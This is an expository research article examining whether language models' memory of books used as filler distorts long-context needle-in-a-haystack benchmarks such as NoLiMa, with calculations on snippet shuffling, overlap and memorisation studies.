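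How much a model knows also depends on its size. *NanoKnow* (2026) compared small language models of different sizes on general-knowledge questions. The larger ones answered more questions without any text, and the smaller ones gained more from a relevant passage. This matches the formula, in which the gain from the text, (1 − m)r, falls as m rises. A test about well-known books can therefore favour a large model over a small one that reads equally well.

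All these estimates assume that supplying the text never makes a model miss a question it would otherwise have got right, but a long input may well confuse a model. On the code questions in LongBench v2, the small model GLM-4-9B scored 34.0% without the text and 28.0% with it, which would make r negative. The difference is only three questions out of 50, so it could be chance. But if the novels had made GPT-4 miss a tenth of the NovelQA questions whose answers it knew, its reading rate on open answers would have been 24% instead of 19%.

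The formula also treats m as fixed, but the text may help a model recall the book. A longer excerpt from *Beloved* made far more of the novel extractable. Similarly, the early chapters of a novel might help a model recall the ending, and the formula would count the resulting answers as reading.

Finally, the reading rate r covers only the questions that the model could not answer from memory. These are more likely to concern passing details, such as candles, than major plot points, such as aliases, and passing details are probably harder to find in a long text. So r may underestimate how well the model reads in general.

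Publishing each question's results with and without the text would remove some of these problems. Testers could then count the questions that the model answered correctly without the book but incorrectly with it. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization* proposes a protocol of this kind that also tests each question with only the relevant passage. It notes that long-context benchmarks generally do not measure all three conditions on the same examples.

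### When the book is only filler

This arithmetic does not apply when the books are only filler. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026), a study of how models find information in their input, hides a sentence of the form "The secret passphrase is CODE" in books from PG19. Each code is five random letters and digits, with at least 60 million possibilities, so the closed-book score is effectively zero. That makes m zero and s equal to r, however well the model knows the books.

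Memory could affect such a test only by changing r, the rate at which the model finds the needle. It could plausibly do this in three ways, one of which would raise the score and two of which would lower it.

#### A needle that stands out

A model finds memorised text easy to predict, so an inserted sentence might be more conspicuous there than in an unfamiliar book. Surprisal measures how unexpected a token is. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave the token, and its unit is the bit:

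surprisal = −log₂ p

A token with a probability of 0.9 has a surprisal of about 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of 0.001 has about 10 bits. In a well-memorised passage, most tokens have a surprisal close to 0.15 bits. If the needle opens with a 10-bit token, that token is more than 60 times as surprising as its neighbours. In an unfamiliar novel, the neighbours might each have a probability of 0.125, or 3 bits, and the same token would be only about three times as surprising as they are.

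This would raise the score on intact, memorised books. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* similarly assumes, without testing this, that familiar filler "would if anything raise the baseline uniformly across models". The effect is unlikely to be uniform, because a haystack made from *Ulysses*, for example, would be predictable to Llama 3.1 70B but largely new to the other six models in the coverage table.

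Models can notice a sentence that does not belong. *TimeStampEval* (2025) mentions that Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, could point out needles that looked out of place. The *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, describes the same behaviour in very long inputs. In its example, the model found the needle and then remarked that the sentence was unrelated to the other documents, which were about distributed systems and compilers.

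That remark was about the topic, and a model can spot a change of topic in documents it has never seen. Similarity between the needle and the haystack affects the score separately from familiarity, and these examples do not show that familiarity adds to that effect. It is also unclear whether surprisal helps a model in this task. The model has to connect the question with the right sentence, and a question about a secret passphrase already shares those words with the needle. Low surprisal in the rest of the text may make no difference when the match is this easy.

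#### Relying on memory and missing the insertion

A model that recognises a passage might process it largely as the memorised version and give too little weight to the added sentence. This would lower the score on memorised books.

The closest thing to an example is an anecdote in the newsletter article *Stop Trusting AI With Your Data. It Doesn't Read, It PRETENDS* (AI Fire, 2026), which retells an informal experiment from the forum Hacker News. The experimenters gave several models all seven Harry Potter books, more than a million words, and asked for every spell. Claude listed 82 different spells with 407 references to them. The experimenters then added two invented spells, Fumbus and Driplo, to scenes in the books and repeated the request. None of the models listed either one.

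The models could have compiled their lists largely from memory, since fan websites catalogue the spells. But they might also have missed two words in a million even if they weren't relying on memory. To tell these explanations apart, the experimenters would have had to hide the same two spells in an equally long fantasy series that the models had not seen, and AI Fire mentions no such comparison. The request also differed from a normal needle question, such as what Fumbus does, which gives the model a word to look for. A model can respond to a request for every spell by reciting a list it has memorised.

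A model's memory of a story can override what a user has just written. In *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, the blogger shubhamg tested how often models wrongly "corrected" users who were right about a detail of a story. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 63% of the time and its successor, Opus 5, 7% of the time. The errors occurred mainly when a false version of the detail was more familiar or more fitting than the true one. This was one person's test, using questions that make the mistake more likely, and it did not involve long inputs.

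The choice of needle may matter. A needle that contradicts the novel, for instance by sending a character to a different city, competes with what the model has memorised, whereas a random passphrase does not. If memorisation does cause models to miss insertions, they should miss needles that alter the story more often than unrelated ones.

Context length might matter too. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, drawing on earlier studies, write that models rely on their training more often as the context grows. Their own experiment was not designed to test this with filler, because every haystack came from Balzac.

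#### Answering from another part of the book

A haystack often contains only part of a novel, but a model may have memorised all of it. If asked who visited a certain house, the model might name a character from a chapter that the tester left out. This would also lower the score, because the right answer is in the needle.

The closest evidence again comes from tests about the books themselves. Wang and colleagues found that models answering NovelQA questions sometimes mixed up characters and places within a novel or between novels, usually when the question was about something minor. They do not report how often this happened. GPT-4 Turbo made a similar mistake when it gave sightseeing tips in the San Francisco needle test, although the tips came from knowledge of the needle's subject rather than of the filler.

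Ebrahimzadeh and Salili chose a fictional world partly because they were concerned that a model might answer questions about real people and events from general knowledge, which they call parametric memory leakage ("parametric" refers to a model's weights). They invented new facts about fictional characters so that the model would have to find the answers in the haystack. This prevents a model from getting the right answer from memory, but a model that knows Balzac can still get a wrong answer that way.

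They also measured how often models made up an answer when the text did not contain one. With the ordinary prompt, the four models avoided this 74% to 87% of the time. The fabricated answers may include both recollections of Balzac and plain inventions, which the published scores do not distinguish. The prompt also encouraged guessing by asking for the most logical answer when the story did not state one.

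This error is more likely with some questions than others. When the answer is a random five-character code, a novel contains nothing similar for a model to recall instead. The error is more likely with BABILong's "Where is Mary?", because *Pride and Prejudice* has a Mary among the Bennet sisters, and a model that knows the novel might place her at home in Longbourn. But if Mary Bennet also appears in the supplied chapters, the same wrong answer could come from reading them rather than from memory.

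### What a direct test would compare

No published test is known to hide the same needles in both memorised and unseen filler, so all three effects are conjectures. On questions whose answers appeared word for word in the inserted facts, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 98.4% in the Balzac haystacks and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 99.4%. Even if memory of the novels caused every error, it lowered their scores by less than two points. It could also have raised them by more than that, because their scores with unfamiliar filler are unknown. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 78.7%, so memory could have harmed it much more, but its errors could also be ordinary failures to find a fact in a long text.

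A tester could run the comparison with novels that a model has demonstrably memorised and novels published after its training cutoff, using the same needles at the same lengths and depths. The books would still differ in style and period, as they do when researchers measure memorisation. A tester could avoid this problem on a small scale with the *Hubble* models. Each has a counterpart trained without the inserted Gutenberg passages, so the tester could give both models the same haystack of those passages, which only one of them had seen in training. The passages are short, though, and would not form an intact book.

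The average score alone might mislead, because memory could make some needles more conspicuous and cause the model to miss others. If the two effects cancelled out, the tester would see no difference between familiar and unfamiliar filler. The wrong answers would be more informative. If a reply names a character who appears nowhere in the haystack, that name must have come from outside the text, and if such replies were common with memorised books but rare with new ones, memory would be the likely cause. A reply that only omits a needle doesn't show whether memory was involved.

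## How NoLiMa builds its text from short snippets

A test maker who can't measure the effect of memorised filler can still try to prevent it, as Modarressi and colleagues did in NoLiMa. In this needle test, the question and the needle have almost no words in common, so memory of the books could interfere more than in a simpler test.

### A question that does not repeat the needle

In the passphrase test, a model can find the needle by searching for words from the question. NoLiMa removes this shortcut. In one of its needles, a character called Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden and infer that someone who lives next to it has been to the city.

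The model has to use knowledge from training to link the opera house to Dresden. NoLiMa therefore relies on general knowledge while trying to exclude memory of particular books. This general knowledge doesn't reveal the answer on its own, because only the needle connects Yuki with the opera house.

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) reuses several NoLiMa needles. In one, a character mentions having been vegan for years. The easier question is who cannot eat fish-based meals. The harder question is who cannot eat Brandade, which takes a second step because the model must also know that Brandade is a dish of salted cod. In another needle, a character is lactose intolerant, and the easier question is about milk and the harder one about cappuccino. Each of these needles has a second version in which the character's name comes at the end of the sentence.

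The name in the needle is arbitrary, and Modarressi and colleagues exclude any name that already occurs in the haystack. If the needle were about Yuki and the books contained another Yuki, the model might attach the wrong facts to the name, and a grader could not tell which Yuki the model meant.

NoLiMa's questions ask for a character, so a model that knows the books could answer with a remembered name. This is much less likely when the answer is a random passphrase. The prompt that Banerjee and colleagues use even introduces the haystack as a "book snippet". The needle also has no words matching the question that would help the model find it. Building the text from short snippets therefore makes more sense in NoLiMa than in a passphrase test, though this is inferred from the design and hasn't been measured.

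### From ten books to one haystack

Modarressi and colleagues started with ten openly licensed books of at least 50,000 tokens each. They built every haystack in the same way:

1. Pick one of the ten books at random.
2. Cut a continuous snippet of fewer than 250 tokens from it.
3. Add the snippet to the end of the haystack.
4. Repeat until the haystack has more than 2,000 lines.

The resulting text has over 60,000 tokens. Its lines average about 30 tokens, or 22 words, so a snippet of nearly 250 tokens contains about eight lines.

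NoLiMa shuffles the snippets in case models have memorised these books. The paper's main text gives no estimate of how much of the books any tested model had memorised, and an open licence is weak evidence of how much a model has memorised, as Cory Doctorow's novel showed.

The procedure destroys the original order almost completely. Nine times out of ten, the next snippet comes from a different book, and when it comes from the same book, it could start anywhere. In a 50,000-token book, the chance that it starts within the 250 tokens after the previous snippet is about 1 in 200. Since the chance of picking the same book is 1 in 10, the overall chance at each join is about 1 in 2,000. A haystack of 240 snippets has 239 joins, so such a rough continuation would occur about once in every eight haystacks.

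*NoLiMa.data*, the guide to the data folder in the team's released code, lists the processing scripts, including a notebook that generates "random books within a range of lines and characters". Character limits are practical because different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. In the news articles that Banerjee and colleagues used for another test, 241,000 characters came to about 58,000 tokens. At that rate, 250 tokens is a little over 1,000 characters.

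The guide does not specify whether the notebook can draw the same passage twice. If each draw is independent, some snippets will overlap, and the haystack will repeat some text.

### How much of each book a haystack contains

A haystack of 60,000 tokens needs at least 60,000 / 250 = 240 snippets, because each snippet is shorter than 250 tokens. At that minimum, each book supplies 24 snippets on average, though random picking would often produce anything from 15 to 33.

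Those 24 snippets contain 6,000 tokens, or 12% of a book of the minimum length. The procedure picks books without regard to length, so a book of 150,000 tokens would also supply 6,000 on average, but that would be only 4% of its text. A haystack therefore contains a small part of each book, in snippets scattered throughout.

Two 250-token snippets overlap if their starting points are fewer than 250 tokens apart. Once the first has its place, the second can start on either side, so about 500 of the 50,000 possible starting points produce an overlap. The probability is therefore about 1%. Twenty-four snippets form

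24 × 23 / 2 = 276 pairs

and 1% of 276 is about 2.8 overlapping pairs for each book, or 28 in the haystack. An overlap is 125 tokens long on average, so roughly 3,500 of the 60,000 tokens would be repeats. Shorter snippets would overlap more often but by less, and the amount of repeated text would stay about the same.

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of snippets, so repetition increases quickly as haystacks get longer. The table assumes ten books of 50,000 tokens, snippets of 250 tokens and independent draws.

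| Haystack length in tokens | Snippets | Snippets per book | Tokens drawn, as a share of each book | Overlapping pairs per book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 128 | 13 | 6% | 0.8 |
| 60,000 | 240 | 24 | 12% | 2.8 |
| 128,000 | 512 | 51 | 26% | 13 |
| 240,000 | 960 | 96 | 48% | 46 |

Banerjee and colleagues used NoLiMa's procedure to build haystacks of up to a million characters, which is roughly the length in the last row. If their books and snippets were these sizes, the snippets drawn from each book would add up to nearly half its length, but only about 38% of the book would appear because some passages would be repeated. The procedure was designed for much shorter texts, and ten books are a small supply for haystacks this long.

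Overlaps matter little in a needle test if the repeated passage is irrelevant to the question. They could matter more if the passage contains something that resembles an answer, because that text would then appear twice.

### Removing rival answers

A long novel may contain a passage that, like the needle, answers the question. If a traveller in one of the books had visited Dresden, for example, the question would have two correct answers. Modarressi and colleagues used two filters to deal with this.

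The first filter removes words that are too similar to those in the questions. A passage about another German city, for example, could distract a model looking for Dresden, even though it doesn't answer the question. The second filter removes unintended answers. Llama 3.3 70B read the text and flagged passages that might answer one of the questions, and people then checked those passages by hand. *NoLiMa.data* describes this manual check as required, so passages are not deleted on the model's judgement alone.

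According to the guide, both scripts run on the books before the notebook cuts and joins them. The team therefore had to filter each book only once, however many haystacks it generated. This order also means that a "continuous" snippet may have a small gap where a filter removed text.

Filtering the text does not remove anything from a model's weights. Suppose one of the novels sent a character to Dresden and the team deleted that passage. A model that had memorised the novel could still recall the trip and name that character, and the grader would mark the answer wrong. With an intact book, the supplied chapters would help the model recall the missing passage. Shuffled snippets give it fewer cues, which makes this error less likely. Without shuffling, filtering might even cause such errors, because the rival answer would remain in the model's memory but not in the text.

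### 7,540 tests and a missing comparison

NoLiMa combines five haystacks, 58 pairs of questions and needles, and 26 positions in the text:

5 × 58 × 26 = 7,540 tests

A model takes all of these tests at every context length up to 32,000 tokens. The team later added lengths of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, using only 11 positions. With the same haystacks and pairs, that would make 3,190 tests per length.

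The tests are less varied than you might expect from their number, because they share only five haystacks. Each haystack appears in 1,508 tests, so an odd passage in one could affect a fifth of the results. All five also come from the same ten books. Assuming each haystack was drawn independently, about 45% of a minimum-length book would appear in at least one of them.

Modarressi and colleagues shuffled the snippets as a precaution and did not test whether this changed anything. They report no scores for intact books, either in the paper's main text or in the results tables published with the code, so their scores don't show whether models would have done better or worse on the original novels.

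Other researchers could make this comparison, because Modarressi and colleagues released the source books, the shuffled haystacks and the needles. Every book has at least 50,000 tokens, or close to that after filtering, so each could fill an intact haystack of 32,000 tokens. The researchers would insert the same needles at the same positions and run the same 7,540 tests.

Thousands of tests share the same five haystacks and 58 pairs, so their results are not independent. If they were, a score of 70% would have a standard error of about 0.5 points, the difference between two such scores would have a standard error of about 0.75, and a two-point effect would be detectable. The real uncertainty is larger. A tester would do better to compare results pair by pair and build more than five haystacks.

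Comparing results on intact books and shuffled snippets would still not isolate memory, because the two differ in more than familiarity. The tester would also need to measure how well each model had memorised each book. A difference found only with memorised books would suggest that memory was the cause, but if it appeared with every book, the cause would more likely be the cutting.

### The scores

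NoLiMa became well known because models that accepted very long inputs did badly on fairly short ones. The first version of the paper, from February 2025, covered 12 models, and the conference version covered 13. Modarressi and colleagues added others until July 2025. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | Claimed window in tokens | Base score | 1,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | Effective length in tokens |
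|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1 million | 97.0% | 95.6% | 87.5% | 79.8% | 16,000 |
| GPT-4o | 128,000 | 99.3% | 98.1% | 89.2% | 69.7% | 8,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 million | 92.6% | 86.4% | 63.9% | 48.2% | 2,000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,000 | 94.5% | 91.0% | 62.7% | 43.2% | 2,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 200,000 | 87.6% | 85.4% | 61.7% | 29.8% | 4,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10 million | 81.7% | 72.3% | 35.5% | 21.6% | 1,000 |
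| Gemma 3 4B | 128,000 | 73.6% | 50.3% | 7.5% | 0.9% | under 1,000 |

The base score is a model's accuracy in short contexts of 250 to 1,000 tokens. It shows whether the model can make the inference at all. The effective length is the longest context at which the model keeps at least 85% of its base score. GPT-4o's base score is 99.3%, so its threshold is 84.4%. It scored 89.2% at 8,000 tokens and 81.6% at 16,000, so its effective length is 8,000.

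In the conference version, 11 of the 13 models scored less than half their base score at 32,000 tokens. The team attributes the decline to attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model draws on. Without matching words, one relevant sentence becomes harder for attention to pick out as the text grows.

The shuffling makes it less likely that Llama 3.1 70B fell from 94.5% to 43.2% because it was following a story it remembered and ignoring the inserted text. The model could recite most of several classic novels, but the shuffled text changes scene every 250 tokens. However, longer contexts also contain more joins between snippets. A context of 250 tokens holds only a snippet or two and one of 32,000 tokens holds at least 128, so the scores cannot separate the effect of length from any effect of the joins.

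Models that reason in writing before they answer did better, but their scores also fell as the context grew. On NoLiMa-Hard, a set of the ten most difficult pairs, OpenAI's o3 fell from 100% in short contexts to 58.5% at 32,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 99.1% to 58.6%, and the older o1 from 99.9% to 31.1%. Reasoning raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 55.5% to 73.0% at 4,000 tokens, but only from 8.9% to 10.1% at 32,000.

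### Results for newer models

All the models in the official table now have successors, but few of those successors have NoLiMa scores. LLM Stats' *NoLiMa 32K Leaderboard* lists only one model, OpenBMB's MiniCPM-SALA, which scored 54.5% at 32,000 tokens. That is higher than most of the 2025 models, but well below GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

Small open-weight models still do poorly on NoLiMa. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B from 30.6% to 4.0%. On a question-answering task, the two scored 77.0% and 75.4% at 32,000 tokens, so they can use long inputs of other kinds. The paper's method, which changes how a model represents token positions, raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score at 32,000 tokens to 29.1%.

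Banerjee and colleagues tested larger and more recent models on a modified version of NoLiMa. They added a second needle that supplies the missing fact, such as what Brandade contains, and asked each model to cite the lines that supported its answer. Across haystacks of 10,000 to a million characters, Gemini 3 Flash correctly cited the first needle 99.5% of the time and the second 99.8%. GPT-5's rates were 95.1% and 98.6%, so long texts made of shuffled snippets evidently gave these two models little difficulty.

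GPT-4o cited the first needle 71.3% of the time but the second only 20.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a similar gap. Banerjee and colleagues treat this as uneven retrieval. It could also mean that the models had learned what was in Brandade during training and could answer without the second needle.

They tested what happens when such knowledge is misleading by using second needles that contradict it, such as a claim that falafel contains minced lamb. With these needles, GLM-5.2's accuracy fell from 79% to 72% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 28% to 8%. Some models evidently relied on their training rather than the text. This knowledge was about food, though, so shuffling snippets from novels does not remove it.

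These results are not directly comparable with the official scores. Banerjee and colleagues generated three haystacks for each length but used only the first, with four needles at four depths. One unusual haystack could therefore affect every result at that length. The second needle also changes the task.

### Other tests that shuffle or join text

Banerjee and colleagues are the clearest example of another team using snippet concatenation. When describing their haystacks, they credit the procedure to NoLiMa and give no reason of their own for using it, so memorisation may have played no part in the choice. Reusing an established benchmark makes results easier to relate to earlier work, so a procedure can spread without anyone testing the reason for it.

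For a separate test, the same team also shuffled text that no model could have memorised from a novel. It used a language model to generate 66,834 one-sentence facts, most about invented companies and people, and put them in a new random order for every trial so that a fixed order of sentences, or a fixed position of the needles, would not influence the results. NoLiMa's shuffling only partly prevents this, because every model reads the same five haystacks.

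Most long-context tests don't need this technique. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) describes several common tests. In one, a model must reproduce a particular reply from a long conversation full of identical requests. In another, it must trace a route through a network, given a list of the connections. BABILong is the only test described there whose filler the paper identifies as book prose, and it keeps the books' sentences in their natural order.

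Book-based tests have more often guarded against memorisation of the answer than of the filler. BABILong, the Balzac study and *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* all do this with invented needles. NoLiMa's arbitrary names give much the same protection, so its shuffling addresses the less direct ways a remembered book might help or mislead a model.

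## What a model can still remember within a short snippet

NoLiMa's shuffling keeps memorisation from affecting a score only if a model's memory of a book is of little help once the book is cut into shuffled snippets. This third premise is open to doubt.

Cutting books into snippets and shuffling them does limit how a model can use memorised text. A model that has memorised *Pride and Prejudice* can predict the sentence after the end of a snippet, but the haystack continues with a different passage, usually from another book. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues got Llama 3 70B to reconstruct the whole of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* very closely from its first 500 tokens. A model that tried to predict a shuffled haystack this way would go wrong at the first join. Shuffling also removes the order of events, so the model cannot use one chapter to anticipate the next, and it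 never sees a long stretch of one book.

Cutting a book into snippets preserves the wording inside each one, the names of characters and places, and the author's style. These may be enough for a model to recognise the book. It could then draw on anything it learned in training about the plot and characters, including parts of the book not in the haystack.

### How much of the wording survives

Because the standard extraction test uses a 50-token prefix, we need to know how many tokens in a snippet have at least 50 tokens of the same passage before them. In a snippet of L tokens, the first k tokens have fewer than k before them, and the other L − k have k or more. The share with at least k is therefore

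(L − k) / L = 1 − k/L

With k = 50, this is 80% for a snippet of 250 tokens, 50% for one of 100 tokens, and zero for one of 50 tokens.

A complete extraction test needs a window of 100 consecutive tokens. In a 250-token snippet, the window can start at any of the first 151 tokens. In the unshuffled book it could start at any of the 250, so shuffling leaves 151/250, or about 60%, of the possible windows intact. The other 99 cross into a different passage.

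| Snippet length in tokens | At least 25 tokens before | At least 50 before | At least 100 before | At least 200 before | Surviving 100-token windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 75% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 250 | 90% | 80% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 95% | 90% | 80% | 90% |

The figures for 250 tokens are a maximum for NoLiMa, because Modarressi and colleagues kept every snippet below that length. If snippet lengths were spread evenly from 1 to 250 tokens, 64% of the tokens in a haystack would follow at least 50 tokens from the same snippet, and 37% of the windows would stay intact.

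Cutting a text into snippets also leaves fewer windows for tokens near the edges of each snippet. In a long text, each token falls within the 50-token continuation of 50 different windows, and Cooper and colleagues counted text as extracted if any window that covered it succeeded. In a 250-token snippet, only the 100th to 201st tokens keep all 50 windows. The 51st token has one, and the first 50 tokens have none. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Pride and Prejudice* was 84%, so cutting the novel into 250-token snippets would leave at most about 67%. Coverage would probably fall further for a book the model has memorised only in patches, because some of those passages can be extracted from just a few starting points.

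Cutting a book into short snippets interferes most with recall that needs a long prefix. For example, the 800-token prefix that made most of *Beloved* extractable would not fit in a 250-token snippet. Even a 200-token prefix with a 50-token continuation would fill the snippet.

Short snippets prevent much of the recall that depends on long context, but only a modest part of what a model can recall from a few lines. A test maker would have to cut the snippets to under 100 tokens, or about 75 words, to make the standard extraction test impossible.

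### Recognising a book from a fragment

A model can recognise a passage's source without reciting it, and recognition takes much less text than recitation. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on passages of 40 to 60 tokens from 571 works of fiction. They hid the only name in each passage, a character's, and asked the models to supply it.

In one passage, a man and his family take seed yams, hoes and machetes to their farm after heavy rain. GPT-4 correctly named the man as Okonkwo, the hero of Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*. The passages give almost no clue to the names. One of the researchers tried the test without looking anything up and got every answer wrong. Answering "Mary", the most common name, every time would have scored 0.6%.

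GPT-4 scored 98% on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 65% on *Frankenstein* and 62% on *Pride and Prejudice*. Across 91 novels published before 1923, it averaged only 24%, and ChatGPT averaged 7%. Both models are now obsolete, but the experiment showed early on that a passage a quarter as long as a NoLiMa snippet could be enough for a model to recall a particular detail of a book.

Models are worse at supplying a name hidden in a passage than at naming the book. *OWL* (Srivastava, Korukluoglu et al., 2025) compared the two tasks on passages averaging 65 tokens from 20 well-known novels, half of them in the public domain. GPT-4o named the correct title and author for 92.3% of the English passages but supplied the hidden name for only 38.6%. Llama 3.1 70B scored 76% and 22.8%. On books published in 2024, which the models had probably not seen, accuracy was close to zero, so the models were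 not working out the titles from the content alone.

Averaged over all the models, accuracy at naming the book was 63.8% when the passage included a character's name and 33.6% when the researchers hid it. NoLiMa's snippets keep the characters' names. Modarressi and colleagues avoided using those names in the needles, but that doesn't stop a model from recognising a book by its characters.

Word order mattered much less. Srivastava and colleagues randomly shuffled all the words within each passage, which disrupts the text far more than NoLiMa's procedure does. On published Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese translations, this lowered accuracy by only six or seven percentage points. They also machine-translated the passages into six languages in which they could find no published translation of the novels, including Yoruba and Tahitian. GPT-4o still identified 69.4% of the books. A model can therefore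 recognise a book from wording it has never seen, if the names and content are familiar.

A NoLiMa haystack also gives the model many chances to recognise each book, since it contains an average of about 24 snippets from each. Suppose that a model recognises only one snippet in twenty, and that the chances are independent. The probability that it recognises at least one of the 24 is

1 − 0.95²⁴ = 71%

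If it recognises one in three, the probability is over 99.9%. Shuffling therefore hides a well-known book much less effectively than one would expect from the length of a single snippet.

Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, likewise observed that models recognised novels from fragments even after other researchers had changed the names, although they give no success rate. They also point out that a model that fails a closed-book test may still benefit from having seen the text in training when a tester supplies that text. This is a particular concern with snippets, because each one supplies part of the text and may help the model recall more than it could from the title alone.

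These experiments are limited evidence about haystacks. The high recognition they found was mostly for famous books, and NoLiMa's ten books may be less familiar. The researchers also asked the models to identify the source, but a model asked to find someone who has been to Dresden doesn't need to identify the novels around the needle, so it may not use the clues.

### When recall depends on position in training

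One study suggests cutting could be more effective than this, at least against recitation. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) found in *Positional Fragility in LLMs* that their models recited a memorised text well from its beginning but poorly from a point slightly further in.

During pretraining, developers divide text into training sequences that fit the model's context window. Xu and colleagues used sequences of 8,192 tokens, each starting with a special token that marks the beginning of a document. They define the offset as the number of tokens skipped after that marker before the prefix starts. With an offset of 128, for example, the tester leaves out the first 128 tokens and starts the prefix at the 129th. A training sequence may begin anywhere in a book, so the offset measures a passage's position in the sequence rather than in the book.

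The researchers trained models with 1 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters from scratch on about 83 billion tokens. Educational web pages made up 98% of the text and Project Gutenberg books the other 2%. The Gutenberg part included groups of 500 sequences that each appeared a set number of times, from 1 to 128. Every repetition of a sequence began and ended at the same place.

To test recall, the team usually gave a model 500 tokens and let it write the next 500 with greedy decoding. The score is the length of the longest series of tokens that appears in the same order in both the output and the original, allowing gaps, divided by the length of the original. Unrelated passages score about 0.18, so a score near that means no detectable recitation.

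When the prefix began at the start of the sequence (an offset of zero), the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.965 on sequences it had seen 128 times. Given only the first 50 tokens, it reproduced the next 8,000 exactly for 248 of the 500 sequences. Recall fell sharply when the prefix started later. In one example from the 1-billion-parameter model, the continuation was nearly perfect at an offset of zero. At an offset of 128, only the first few tokens matched, and at 2,048 the continuation contained scattered fragments of the original and kept repeating the same sentence pattern.

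Longer prefixes improved recall at offsets above zero, but never to its level at the start of the sequence. A larger model didn't solve the problem either, since the 3-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 8-billion one at offsets of 64 and 128. Xu and colleagues also retrained the smallest model so it could not use the start marker. Recall at an offset of zero barely changed, so the opening words themselves must have been enough to trigger the recitation.

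#### Text that a model cannot recite but still finds familiar

Xu and colleagues then replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each repeated sequence with unrelated excerpts from other Gutenberg books. The remaining text appeared up to 256 times in training, but always at least 4,000 tokens into a sequence.

This stopped the recitation, but the models still learned the text, as their perplexity shows. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model with 500-token prefixes. For the original sequences, the prefixes come from the start, and for the moved text, they come from the start of the part that stayed in place.

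| Times seen in training | Overlap, original sequences | Overlap, moved text | Perplexity, original sequences | Perplexity, moved text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.185 | 0.176 | 16.1 | 82.2 |
| 8 | 0.191 | 0.179 | 3.4 | 12.8 |
| 16 | 0.372 | 0.182 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| 32 | 0.710 | 0.181 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| 128 | 0.965 | 0.181 | 1.0 | 3.6 |

After 128 repetitions, the overlap for the moved text was still no higher than for unrelated passages, but its perplexity had fallen from 82.2 to 3.6, or from 6.4 bits of surprisal per token to 1.8. This fall probably exaggerates the effect of repetition, because the starting figure is unusually high. Even the 1-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of only 40.8 on moved text it had seen once. Still, 3.6 is much lower than the 16.1 for original sequences that the model had seen once.

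At a perplexity of 3.6, the model typically assigns each correct token a probability of about 28%. The probability of 50 correct tokens in a row is then around 10⁻²⁸, so an extraction test would not detect this memory.

A short prefix was enough to make the moved text predictable. After 256 repetitions, the perplexity of the moved text was 3.6 with a 50-token prefix and 3.5 with a 500-token one. Both figures are averages over the next 500 tokens, so most of those tokens had more context than a snippet would provide. But the average would have been noticeably higher if the text had been much harder to predict just after the short prefix. A 250-token snippet may therefore be long enough for the model to regain most of the benefit of the repetitions.

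Xu and colleagues thus provide evidence for and against the third premise. A snippet from the middle of a training sequence may not trigger recitation, but its wording can still be familiar to the model. When the book is used as filler, this familiarity is more relevant than recitation.

### Why larger models can recite from the middle of a book

The position effect seems to conflict with the extraction of whole books. Cooper and colleagues started their 50-token prefixes at points throughout each book, without knowing where its training sequences had begun, and Llama 3.1 70B's coverage was still above 80% for several classics. If recall generally failed a hundred tokens into a sequence, they should have extracted little more than occasional passages.

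Model size is an obvious difference, since the largest model Xu and colleagues trained had 8 billion parameters. Their larger models needed fewer repetitions to recite a text from the start, about 64 for the smallest, 32 for the next and 16 for the largest. They estimate that a 70-billion-parameter model might need only two or three, but this is a projection from three models. Size also cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B is about as large as their largest model and its coverage of *Pride and Prejudice* was 57%.

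Differences between copies of a book may matter more. In the experiment, every copy of a sequence started at the same token. In real training data, copies of a famous novel come from different editions and websites, with different introductions and page headings, so the sequence boundaries are likely to fall in different places. A web page that quotes a passage from chapter 20 may also put that passage near the start of a sequence.

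Random boundaries alone could explain the results only if a model trained on a great many copies of a book. With sequences of 8,192 tokens, a passage would start within the first 64 tokens of a sequence in one copy out of 128. The 8-billion-parameter model needed 16 repetitions, which would take about 2,000 copies. Two or three repetitions would take about 250 to 400. When Chang and colleagues searched Google for ten-word extracts, they got an average of 2,590 results for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 279 for *Anne of Green Gables*. Training on 2,000 copies is therefore conceivable for *Alice*, but few other books are copied that often, and developers remove many duplicates before training.

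Variation between copies could also teach a model to predict a passage from the words just before it. If the passage appears at many different positions, the model can't rely on the opening of the sequence. The experiment with moved text does not rule this out, because the memorised text always followed an unrelated opening of the same length. Xu and colleagues could test this by shifting the boundaries each time a sequence appeared.

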